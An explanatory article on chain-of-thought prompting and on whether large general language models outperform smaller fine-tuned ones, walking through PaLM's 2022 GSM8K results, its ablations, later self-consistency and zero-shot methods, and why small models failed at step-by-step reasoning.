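# Chain-of-thought prompting, and whether large general models beat small specialised ones on hard tasks

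## What is being compared

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text, and a single model can translate a letter, write a program or work through a mathematics problem. Someone with a hard task can use a large general model, trained on text of every kind, as it stands, or take a smaller model and train it further for the task. The smaller model costs less to run, while the larger one needs no new training data and can do other work as well. Which of them does the hard task better has been in dispute since *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, given eight worked examples, beat models trained specifically for school math problems.

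### Size

A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to improve its output, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. A "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token, which is a word or a piece of one. Many of the largest models now use a mixture of experts instead. In these models, a gating function sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026). Their size can therefore be given as total parameters or as active parameters, which are the ones used for a given token.

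Whether Mixtral 8x7B, a 2024 model, counts as small depends on whether memory or processing power is in short supply. It has 47 billion parameters in total, of which about 13 billion are active for each token. Each layer has eight experts, and a router picks two of them for each token. If *s* is the size of the part that all tokens share and *e* is the size of one expert summed over all layers, both in billions of parameters, then *s* + 8*e* = 47 and *s* + 2*e* = 13. This gives about 5.7 billion parameters for each expert and 1.7 billion for the shared part. Computation per token depends on the active count, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, so Mixtral needs about as much arithmetic as a dense model with 13 billion parameters. But all 47 billion parameters must still be held in memory, and the amount of knowledge the model can store also depends on the total.

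The meaning of "small" and "large" has also changed. Wei and colleagues tested thirteen models of stated or presumed size, from 350 million parameters to 540 billion. The 20-billion-parameter model of *UL2* (2022) was then middling, with seven of the others smaller and five larger. Four years later, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) calls a model of 26 billion parameters "Mini" and one of 6 billion "Nano". Some open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are much larger. NVIDIA lists Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at one trillion parameters, and *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a successor with 2.8 trillion.

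| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | all |
| UL2 | 2022 | 20 billion | all |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | all |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2024 | 47 billion | 13 billion |
| Trinity Mini | 2026 | 26 billion | 3 billion |
| Trinity Large | 2026 | 400 billion | 13 billion |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2026 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

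Trinity Large is more than eight times the size of Mixtral, but the two have the same number of active parameters. A single family can now cover most of this range. The models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) run from 0.9 billion parameters, for phones, to 375 billion, of which 23 billion are active.

### Training and prompting

All of these models are first pre-trained on a very large body of text, adjusting their parameters to predict each next token. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens and the three Trinity models on 10 to 17 trillion, so even the Nano, with a thirtieth of GPT-3's parameters, was trained on more than thirty times as much text. A small model from 2026 is therefore not equivalent to a small model from 2022, and the fairest comparisons are between models from about the same time.

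Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of a chosen task. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on about 7,500 solved school problems. The models were still trained to predict the next token, but the tokens now came from solutions. Fine-tuning produces a separate copy of the model, with altered parameters, for each task. A specialised model is one that has been fine-tuned for a single task or domain, and it may be small or large.

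*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported that fine-tuning usually needs thousands or tens of thousands of examples per task, and proposed few-shot prompting as an alternative. The user puts a few solved examples in the model's input before the new question, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the method one-shot prompting when there is one example and zero-shot prompting when there are none.

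A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. Chain-of-thought prompting, in its original form, is few-shot prompting with such steps written into the examples. Wei and colleagues illustrate it with a problem in which Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An ordinary example would give the question and then the answer, 11, while a chain-of-thought example also includes the working between them: two cans of three make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then writes out its own working for the new question in the same format. Each extra token means another pass through the network, so a problem with more steps gets more computation, and later steps can build on earlier ones. Wei and colleagues left open how faithfully the written steps reflect the computation inside the network. Users can also ask for steps without giving examples.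 Reasoning models, a later development, write long chains of thought without being asked, because their developers trained them to.

Training a model to write good steps takes many worked solutions, and Wei and colleagues noted that these are costly to produce by hand. Distillation avoids this cost by having a stronger model, the teacher, write solutions to a large number of problems. The developers usually discard the solutions with wrong answers and fine-tune a smaller model, the student, on the rest. This method requires that someone has already built the teacher.

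Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't need a teacher. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so. This works only where a program can check the answer, as with math problems that have a numerical answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. The model must also already solve the problem occasionally, because otherwise there are no successful attempts to reinforce.

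### One attempt or many

Most models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong answer on the next. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of *k* attempts (Cobbe and colleagues used the same measure under the name test@N). When a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of at least one success is

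1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each problem on any one try (*p* = 0.2), its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@10 is 89%. A model that always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the others scores 20% on both measures. A wide gap between the two measures means that the model can produce right answers but does not do so reliably.

Taking advantage of that gap requires a way to pick the right attempt. The simplest is a majority vote over the final answers. Cobbe and colleagues instead used a verifier, a second model that scores candidate solutions. They first fine-tuned a generator on the training problems and had it write 100 solutions to each. They marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, then trained the verifier to predict those marks. For a new problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and they took the highest-scoring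 one as the answer. The marking was easy but imperfect, because solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning went into the training data as correct.

Long chains of thought and repeated attempts are both forms of test-time compute, the computation used to answer a question after training. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token it writes. A model with 3 billion active parameters that makes ten attempts of 10,000 tokens each does as much arithmetic as one with 300 billion that answers once in 1,000 tokens.

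### The tests

GSM8K has about 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps to solve, with 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Cobbe and colleagues, who made it, thought a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. In one of their sample problems, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people. Half of the people drink three sodas each, two drink four each and one drinks five, and the solver must find how many are left. The guests drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of the 36, which leaves 14. The printed solution gives 11 because it adds a stray 3 to the total drunk. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of the problems contain errors serious enough to spoil them, so differences between scores very near 100% mean little.

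The AIME, or American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a competition for strong secondary school students. According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs it, each paper has 15 questions to be answered in three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are two papers a year, which AI developers commonly combine into a test of 30 problems. The first problem in *2026 AIME II Solutions*, from LIVE by Po-Shen Loh, is to find the sum of the tenth terms of all arithmetic sequences of integers that start at 4 and contain both 24 and 34. The step between terms must divide both 20 and 30, so it is 1, 2, 5 or 10. The tenth terms are then 13, 22, 49 and 94, and the answer is 178. Blind guessing almost never works on such questions, and a program can mark them instantly. But with only 30 problems, each one counts for more than three percentage points.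 If a model had an even chance of solving each problem, its score would vary by about nine points between sittings through luck alone, so careful evaluators average over many sittings.

GPQA-Diamond tests graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry with 198 multiple-choice questions drawn from a set of 448. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), a question was selected only if two experts in the field both answered it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts who tried it got it wrong. On the full set, experts scored 65% and non-experts 34%, although the non-experts could use the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Random guessing gives 25%. A sample question in Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a public version of the test, gives the lifetimes of two short-lived quantum states and asks which of four energy gaps would be wide enough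 to tell them apart. A solver has to know that the shorter a state lasts, the less sharply defined its energy is, but the arithmetic after that is easy. GPQA-Diamond depends more on stored knowledge than GSM8K and the AIME do.

Any of these questions can end up in the text that models train on, which is called contamination. A model may then answer from memory instead of reasoning. To avoid contamination, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) does not reproduce or paraphrase any GPQA question. The AIME is partly protected because its problems are new every year, but only for models whose training ended before the exam.

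### Four differences

A small specialised model and a large general one can differ in size, training for the task, help from a stronger model, and test-time compute. Suppose a company announces that its model with 3 billion parameters has matched one with 300 billion on the AIME. The small model may have trained on a hundred thousand competition problems, while the large one had no special preparation. A stronger model, perhaps the same large model, may have written the solutions in that training data. The small model's score may also come from a vote over dozens of attempts, while the large model had only one. The matching scores would then not isolate the effect of size.

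It matters a good deal whether a small model's result comes from training for the task, from a large teacher model, or from extra attempts. If it comes from training for the task, the small model may do badly on a neighbouring task that the large one handles easily. If it comes from a teacher, the small model takes few resources to copy and run, but its makers could not have built it without the large model and may need another one to improve it. If it comes from extra attempts, the small model may save its user memory but no computation.

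An experiment on size alone would keep the other three fixed. Developers who want to build the best possible model have little reason to run one, and they often change several things at once. The first step in reading each of the eight comparisons below, from PaLM in 2022 to the agents of 2026, is therefore to identify which of the four varied.

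## PaLM 540B against fine-tuned models on math word problems, 2022

### The fine-tuned opponent

PaLM 540B was compared on GSM8K with a version of GPT-3 that Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI had built for the test in 2021. They first fine-tuned GPT-3, then added a verifier to choose among many solutions.

Cobbe and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 7,500 training problems, going through the set twenty times, and had it write one solution to each test problem. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, solved 33% of them, according to the comparison in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022). From the trend across model sizes, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning alone would need a model of 10^16 parameters, about 57,000 times the size of GPT-3, to reach 80%.

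Multi-step problems are hard for a model like GPT-3 because it can't erase a mistake after writing it. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a six-step solution will be right only 53% of the time. Some of GPT-3's mistakes were plain arithmetic, so Cobbe and colleagues gave it a calculator. They marked the calculations in the training solutions, and the model learned to mark its own in the same way. At test time, a program filled in the result of each marked calculation.

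For the second stage they trained a new generator for only two passes through the problems. Longer training kept improving the model's single best answer but made its 100 attempts more alike, so fewer problems had a right answer among them. The verifier, another copy of GPT-3, learned from the generator's roughly 750,000 solutions to estimate after every token how likely a solution was to end in the right answer. Using it to pick the best of 100 solutions raised the result from 33% to 55%, the figure that Wei and Zhou (2022) cite in *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* as the previous record.

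Cobbe and colleagues estimated that verification helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger, because a generator and verifier of 6 billion parameters each together did slightly better than the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model alone. However, writing 100 solutions with the small generator and reading them with the verifier takes about seven times as much arithmetic as writing one solution of the same length with the large model.

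With the 6-billion-parameter models, drawing more solutions per problem raised scores up to about 400 solutions. Beyond that, scores fell, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier mistakenly rates highly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the verifier often relied on rough cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

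### Eight examples in a prompt

Wei and colleagues wrote step-by-step solutions to eight problems by hand and put them in PaLM's input before each test question, without changing the model's parameters. For comparison, they used an ordinary few-shot prompt that gave the same eight problems with only the answers. They did not test different wordings of the steps to find the best one.

PaLM answered by greedy decoding, which means that it took the most probable token at every point. It therefore made one attempt at each problem, where GPT-3 had made a hundred. With the ordinary prompt it solved 17.9% of GSM8K, and with the chain-of-thought prompt 56.9%. (The models in the same study with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained nothing on GSM8K from the steps.)

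The fine-tuned GPT-3 had used a calculator, so Wei and colleagues also tested PaLM with one. After PaLM finished a chain of thought, a program recomputed each equation and carried the corrected result into later equations. This raised PaLM's score to 58.6%. When Wei and Zhou announced the record, they reported 58% for PaLM and 55% for the fine-tuned GPT-3.

PaLM's 3.6-point lead over the verifier system on GSM8K could plausibly be luck. The test has about 1,000 questions, so a score near 57% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points if the models' errors are unrelated. Cobbe and colleagues also reported that fixing bugs in their calculator raised the verifier's results by about one point. It is safer to call the two systems roughly level on this test than to call PaLM the clear winner.

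They got there at very different cost, however. GPT-3 needed 7,500 solved problems, two rounds of training and 100 attempts at each question, and PaLM needed eight solved problems and one attempt. If the solutions are of equal length, writing and scoring 100 of them with two 175-billion-parameter models takes about 65 times as much arithmetic as writing one with PaLM. (This leaves out the work of reading PaLM's prompt, which is the same for every question and so needs processing only once.)

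### The other four tests

Wei and colleagues used the same eight examples for three more sets of word problems, called SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS. The algebra problems in AQuA are multiple-choice, so for those they used four examples from AQuA's training set. The table gives PaLM's scores beside the previous best, in percent. Where the original researchers published no parameter count, the size is estimated from the type of network.

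| Test | Previous best model | Its size | Its score | PaLM, answers only | PaLM, chain of thought | PaLM, with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Fine-tuned GPT-3 with verifier | 175 billion, twice | 55 | 17.9 | 56.9 | 58.6 |
| SVAMP | T5 trained on database queries | 11 billion | 57.4 | 69.4 | 79.0 | 79.8 |
| MAWPS | RoBERTaGen | probably hundreds of millions | 88.4 | 79.2 | 93.3 | 93.5 |
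| ASDiv | Graph2Tree | probably millions | 75.3 | 72.1 | 73.9 | 72.6 |
| AQuA | LSTM that writes programs | probably a few million | 37.9 | 25.2 | 35.8 | 35.8 |

PaLM 540B beat the best fine-tuned models on GSM8K, SVAMP and MAWPS and came within about two points of them on ASDiv and AQuA. The two models that beat it were the smallest of the five fine-tuned models. Any conclusion from this depends on how each record was set, because scores in the same row do not always come from the same questions.

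*Reasoning Like Program Executors* (Pi, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes the model that held the SVAMP record before PaLM. The researchers trained T5, a general Google model, to predict the results of database queries, hoping that skill at executing programs would carry over to reasoning in ordinary language. They then fine-tuned it on DROP, a set of reading questions that often involve numbers. To see whether the ability transferred, they tested the model on SVAMP without training it on that dataset, and used only the addition and subtraction problems. PaLM scored 12 points higher even without writing out reasoning steps, so its general ability was enough to beat the record without chain of thought.

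On MAWPS, Wei and colleagues credit the previous best score, 88.4%, to Pi and colleagues in one place and to Lan, Wang and colleagues (2021) in another. The latter's *MWPToolkit*, a comparison of 17 solvers, reports that score for a model built on RoBERTa, a pre-trained network for reading text. PaLM's score is the average over four groups of problems, and nearly all the benefit of reasoning steps came from MultiArith, whose problems take several steps. PaLM's score there rose from 42.2% to 94.7%. On SingleOp, whose problems take one step, it scored 94.1% with or without reasoning steps.

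Graph2Tree, which held the record on ASDiv, is a much simpler system. It represents the quantities in a problem as a graph and produces an equation, and it was not pre-trained on general text. Lan and colleagues trained it on four fifths of a 1,238-problem subset of ASDiv and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this with a different fifth each time until every problem had been used for testing. The full set has about 2,300 problems, and Wei and colleagues do not mention using a subset, so PaLM was probably tested on a different set of questions.

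Graph2Tree also had the advantage of learning patterns specific to this dataset. *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* (2021) reports a test that removed the question from each problem and left only the story. A Graph2Tree model with RoBERTa's word representations still gave the expected answer to 64.4% of the ASDiv subset, evidently by inferring the usual question from the story. On SVAMP, whose problems make the question harder to infer, it scored 30.8% without the questions, and the best Graph2Tree score with them was only 43.8%. PaLM, prompted with eight examples from other sources, depended far less on the style of one dataset and scored 79.0% on SVAMP and 73.9% on ASDiv.

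Wei and colleagues attribute the AQuA record of 37.9% to Piekos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2021), whose *Measuring and Improving BERT's Mathematical Abilities by Predicting the Order of Reasoning* lists that figure. But Piekos and colleagues' own model, based on Google's BERT, scored 37.0%. The 37.9% comes from *MathQA*, by Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019).

Amini and colleagues paid crowd workers to translate AQuA problems into short programs, and extended these to a set of about 37,000 problems. One problem is to find how long a 110-metre train moving at 72 kilometres an hour takes to cross a 132-metre bridge. The program adds the two lengths, converts the speed to metres per second and divides, which gives about 12 seconds. The researchers trained a network to write such programs, then ran each one and matched the result to the five answer options. The network was an LSTM, a type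 that reads text one word at a time, with two layers of 100 units. A standard LSTM layer of that width with 100 inputs has about 80,000 parameters. Even with its word representations, the whole model probably had no more than a few million, which makes PaLM on the order of a hundred thousand times larger.

PaLM's lower score than so small a model is weak evidence, because the AQuA test has only about 250 questions and the gap of 2.1 points comes to five of them. Guessing gives 20%, and neither model scored far above that. Specialised models' scores on AQuA were also fragile. When Piekos and colleagues put the right answer in each of the five positions in turn and gave credit only for getting all five versions right, their model's score fell from 37.0% to 11.0%.

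In the same study, Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, did beat both records with chain-of-thought prompting, scoring 80.4% on ASDiv and 45.3% on AQuA.

### Why the steps helped

A chain of thought sets out the equation, gives the model more tokens in which to compute, and may help it recall relevant knowledge. Wei and colleagues tested three altered prompts to separate these effects. They ran the prompts on both PaLM and LaMDA, an earlier Google model with 137 billion parameters, but published exact scores only for LaMDA.

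| Prompt given to LaMDA | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 6.5% | 29.5% | 40.1% | 43.2% |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4% | 35.1% | 45.9% | 50.1% |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4% | 28.0% | 39.4% | 41.3% |
| Answer, then reasoning | 6.1% | 30.7% | 38.6% | 43.6% |
| Chain of thought, then answer | 14.3% | 36.7% | 46.6% | 57.9% |

The benefit of a chain of thought does not come from the equation alone. A prompt with only the equation does nearly as well on SVAMP and ASDiv, since one can usually read the equation straight off a problem of one or two steps, but it does not help at all on GSM8K. One GSM8K problem asks for Mike's total score if he scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a game and 25% more in the second 20. With the equation-only prompt, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which applies the percentage to the minutes instead of the points. The expression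 actually equals 9, which happens to be the right answer. With a chain of thought, LaMDA first worked out that Mike scored 4 × 1.25 = 5 points in the second period, and then added the 4.

One experiment tested whether extra computation alone is enough to improve answers. LaMDA was prompted to write a row of dots, as many as the equation had characters, before it answered. Each dot gave it another pass through the network, but it scored about the same as with the ordinary prompt. This rules out the idea that any extra tokens would work as well as a chain of thought. It doesn't show that extra computation is unimportant, because a row of dots can't record an intermediate result, LaMDA wasn't trained to use dots, and a full chain of thought is usually longer than its equation.

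The last variation put the reasoning after the answer. The examples contained the same worked solutions and could have activated the same knowledge, but LaMDA had to answer before writing any steps, and the benefit disappeared. The difference was larger on a toy task of joining the last letters of two names, where "Amy Brown" gives "yn". LaMDA scored 77.5% with the steps first and 0% with the answer first. So the model does use the steps it has written, at least on these tasks.

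The choice of examples mattered less. Two other members of the team wrote their own solutions to the eight problems, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with those, against 14.3% with the originals. It scored 12.6% to 12.7% with three random sets of eight problems from the GSM8K training data, which had solutions written by paid contractors, and 11.1% with solutions in a deliberately terse style. All of these scores are well above the 6.5% it reached with standard prompting, but they vary enough that PaLM's result might also have been a few points higher or lower with another author's examples. Some other tasks were much more sensitive to the prompt. Two members of the team could not write one that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

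Wei and colleagues also read 100 of LaMDA's GSM8K solutions. Among 50 with the right answer, the reasoning was sound in nearly all. In one exception, the problem asked how many of 36 penguins are left after a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. LaMDA calculated that 12 were in the cave and gave that as the answer, which is correct only because the number left is also 12. Among 50 wrong solutions, 46% were almost right, with a calculation error, a mixed-up quantity or one missing step. The other 54% were based on a misreading of the problem or were incoherent. A calculator can fix only the calculation errors, which is consistent with the small gain that PaLM got from using one.

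### Commonsense questions

Chain-of-thought prompting suits math word problems because their solutions divide naturally into steps. Wei and colleagues also tested it on questions that depend on everyday knowledge, with more mixed results.

StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts. For example, to decide whether a pear would sink in water, a model must recall the density of a pear and compare it with that of water. PaLM scored 68.6% with an ordinary prompt. Wei and colleagues report two scores for the chain-of-thought prompt, 75.6% in their text and 77.8% in their full table, and don't explain the difference. Both are above 69.4%, the best single-model result on the public leaderboard in May 2022.

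Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM 540B's score on CommonsenseQA only slightly, from 78.1% to 79.9%. A typical question is where Sammy should go to find people, with "populated areas" among the options. Writing out the reasoning adds little when a question needs only one obvious inference, and it can lower accuracy. On the same test, GPT-3's score fell from 79.5% to 73.5% with chain-of-thought prompting, and Codex's fell from 82.3% to 77.9%.

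Chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM 540B's accuracy at judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible from 80.5% to 95.4%. A sports enthusiast without reference material scored 84%. In one of the sentences, João Moutinho catches a pass in an American football championship. The model has to recall that he plays soccer, recognise that the championship is in American football, and compare the two. A right answer is weaker evidence of good reasoning here than on GSM8K, because a model that answers yes or no at random is right half the time.

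### Prompting against training

The specialised model that PaLM 540B beat on GSM8K was a fine-tuned GPT-3, which was among the largest language models at the time. PaLM was about three times the size of GPT-3, or one and a half times the size of the generator and verifier together, so the result does not show a large general model beating a small specialised one.

PaLM and GPT-3 both wrote chains of thought, so this does not explain why PaLM won. Cobbe and colleagues had trained GPT-3 on full written solutions. When they fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter version to give the answer alone, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. GPT-3 learned to write out its reasoning from thousands of examples that changed its parameters, while PaLM picked up the format from eight examples in its input.

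The two systems also differed in size and test-time compute, and neither was trained on the outputs of a stronger model. A fairer comparison of prompting and training would use models of the same size, and the GPT-3 results come close to that. All scores below are for GSM8K.

| Model | Size | Worked examples | Attempts | Score | With calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 175 billion | 7,500 in training | 1 | – | 33% |
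| GPT-3, fine-tuned with verifier | 175 billion, twice | 7,500 in training | 100 | – | 55% |
| GPT-3, chain-of-thought prompt | 175 billion | 8 in the prompt | 1 | 46.9% | 49.6% |
| PaLM, chain-of-thought prompt | 540 billion | 8 in the prompt | 1 | 56.9% | 58.6% |
| Codex, chain-of-thought prompt | not stated | 8 in the prompt | 1 | 63.1% | 65.4% |

With one attempt each, the prompted GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned one, 49.6% to 33%. The fine-tuned model beat the prompted one by about five percentage points once it had a verifier and 100 attempts. At this size, extensive specialised training and computation still produced better results than prompting, which matched them only with the larger PaLM.

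Even this comparison is imperfect, because it used two different versions of GPT-3. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the original 2020 model. Wei and colleagues prompted text-davinci-002, a later version that they presumed to be one of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which were further trained to follow instructions. Some of the 16-point advantage in single attempts may come from that training, but nobody tested prompting and fine-tuning on the same version.

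Codex had the best score on GSM8K, more than six points ahead of PaLM, but Wei and colleagues do not give its size. Its lead may owe something to its training on code, since programs, like solutions to word problems, build up a result through intermediate values. The study's results cannot show whether it does, because Codex differs from the other models in too many ways.

The prompted models had a wider range than the fine-tuned GPT-3. With the same eight examples, PaLM also beat the previous best results on SVAMP and MAWPS, and with different examples it did well on commonsense questions, including some about sport. Cobbe and colleagues published no results for their system outside GSM8K, and they would have needed thousands of new solutions to train it for another subject.

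### Doing without examples, and voting

Kojima and colleagues soon found that even the eight examples were mostly unnecessary. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question and had the model write out its reasoning. They then fed that reasoning back to the model, followed by a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number it produced as the answer. This raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith.

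Their results separate the effect of the examples from that of the steps. On GSM8K, eight examples without reasoning raised text-davinci-002's score from 10.4% to only 15.6%. Asking for steps without any examples raised it to 40.7%, and eight examples with reasoning raised it to 48.7%. Most of the improvement came from getting the model to write steps at all. The model already had the ability after OpenAI's training, and the examples mainly elicited it and showed the expected format. PaLM improved similarly, from 12.5% to 43.0%, when asked for steps without examples. As with Wei and colleagues' prompts, the method did not help on CommonsenseQA, where text-davinci-002 dropped from 68.8% to 64.6%.

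A second improvement let PaLM make many attempts at each question, as GPT-3 had. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) replaced greedy decoding with a vote. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question, choosing its tokens partly at random, and the most common final answer becomes its answer. The method needs no verifier or further training.

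Voting works when the right answer is the most common one, even if most attempts are wrong. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of reaching the right answer to a problem, and its mistakes spread evenly over six wrong answers at 10% each. In a vote over a few dozen attempts, the right answer will nearly always come first. If most of the model's mistakes lead to the same wrong answer, voting makes it less likely to get the problem right. A good verifier could still pick out the right answer in that case, since only one attempt has to be correct.

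With voting, PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.9% to 74.4%, almost 20 points above the fine-tuned GPT-3 and its verifier. This result is far more decisive than the original record, and the comparison is fairer because both systems now made many attempts. Voting also worked well with the prompt that has no examples, which reached 70.1% on PaLM. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (November 2022) lists chain of thought with voting as the previous best method on AQuA and SVAMP as well as GSM8K. AQuA was one of the two benchmarks on which PaLM had originally lost, so that result was reversed within the year.

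*Program of Thoughts Prompting* addressed the weakness in arithmetic by having the model write its reasoning as a program, which a computer then ran, rather than by correcting the sums in a finished chain of thought. With greedy decoding, this improved on chain of thought by more than 8% on GSM8K and AQuA, and by roughly 20% on two sets of questions about company finances, where models often miscalculate with numbers in the millions. Adding a calculator to an ordinary chain of thought helped much less. The method resembles that of Amini and colleagues, whose small LSTM also relied on a computer for the arithmetic, but a prompted model could write such programs without training on 37,000 annotated problems.

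Minerva, another 2022 system, was both large and specialised. Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google trained PaLM further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and described the result that June in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. On GSM8K, the largest Minerva model, with 540 billion parameters, scored 58.8% in one attempt, hardly better than PaLM, and 78.5% with voting. On MATH, a set of much harder competition problems, the extra training raised the one-attempt score from 8.8% to 33.6%, and voting raised it to 50.3%.

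## Why small models failed at chain of thought in 2022, and what changed

Eight worked examples raised PaLM 540B's score on GSM8K by 39 points but lowered the scores of much smaller models. Wei and colleagues gave the same prompts to models from four families. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved.

| Model | Parameters | Answers only | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
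| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| GPT-3 | 350 million | 2.2 | 0.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-3 | 1.3 billion | 2.4 | 0.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
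| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

All seven models with fewer than 10 billion parameters did worse when they wrote out steps. Each drop was small, and PaLM 8B's drop of 0.8 points could easily be luck on a test of about 1,000 questions. But if writing out steps made no difference and the seven results were independent, all seven scores would fall less than 1% of the time.

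The size at which chain-of-thought prompting began to help depended on the model family. Wei and colleagues concluded that it was about 100 billion parameters, but in their own results PaLM 62B tripled its score. LaMDA 68B gained only 2.5 points, and even LaMDA 137B reached less than half of PaLM 62B's score.

Differences in training probably account for much of this. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that training PaLM 62B took about 2.9 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, more than twice as many as LaMDA 68B. PaLM 62B beat chance on 14 other tasks where LaMDA 137B and the largest GPT-3 did not. They suggest that PaLM may have benefited from reading numbers digit by digit and from training data with more code and more languages than LaMDA's. Separating these causes would mean training many variants of a large model, which costs too much.

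The threshold was lower for easier problems. On MultiArith, which is easier than GSM8K, chain of thought raised PaLM 8B's accuracy from 4.2% to 15.8% and PaLM 62B's from 7.3% to 73.7%. GPT-3 6.7B's accuracy still fell, from 4.5% to 2.8%.

### What went wrong in the steps

Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought and often failed even to copy a procedure. In the toy task of joining the last letters of two names, the examples show every step, and the model only has to repeat them with new names. PaLM 540B did this almost perfectly and PaLM 62B got about 85% right, but PaLM 8B got less than 20% right.

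Small models were also bad at arithmetic. When a calculator corrected the arithmetic in UL2's chains of thought, the model's score on the easy problems of MAWPS rose from 19.1% to 42.7%. On the harder problems of GSM8K, its score rose only from 4.4% to 6.9%, so UL2 was mostly setting up the wrong calculations there.

Some chains of thought never reached an answer because the model repeated itself or strayed from the question. This helps explain why writing out steps could be worse than answering at once. On StrategyQA's yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives about 50%, the smallest GPT-3 scored 20.6% with the ordinary prompt and 0.9% with a chain of thought. Most of its outputs probably contained no usable answer, since bad reasoning alone would be unlikely to push the score so far below chance.

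To see what a larger model does better, Wei and colleagues read 45 of PaLM 62B's wrong solutions to math problems. In 20 of them the model had misunderstood the problem, in 18 it had left out a step, and the other 7 had faults such as repetition or invented facts. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces Tracy gets from a wire 4 feet long. PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. PaLM 540B converted the length to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8. In another problem, four schools each send two basketball teams of five players, with a coach for each team. PaLM 62B counted 40 players but only 4 coaches, while PaLM 540B counted all 8 coaches and got the correct total of 48 people.

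PaLM 540B corrected a substantial share of the errors in all three groups, so no single skill, such as arithmetic, accounts for the improvement. This spread is more informative than the number of corrections, because the overall scores already imply that there would be many. To get from 29.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, the larger model has to solve at least 39% of the problems that the smaller one misses.

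Small improvements in each of these skills can add up to a large difference in score, because one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a solution of *n* steps is right with probability *p*^*n*. GSM8K problems need at most eight steps. A model that gets 95% of its steps right would solve 66% of eight-step problems, compared with 17% for a model that gets 80% right and 0.4% for one that gets 50% right.

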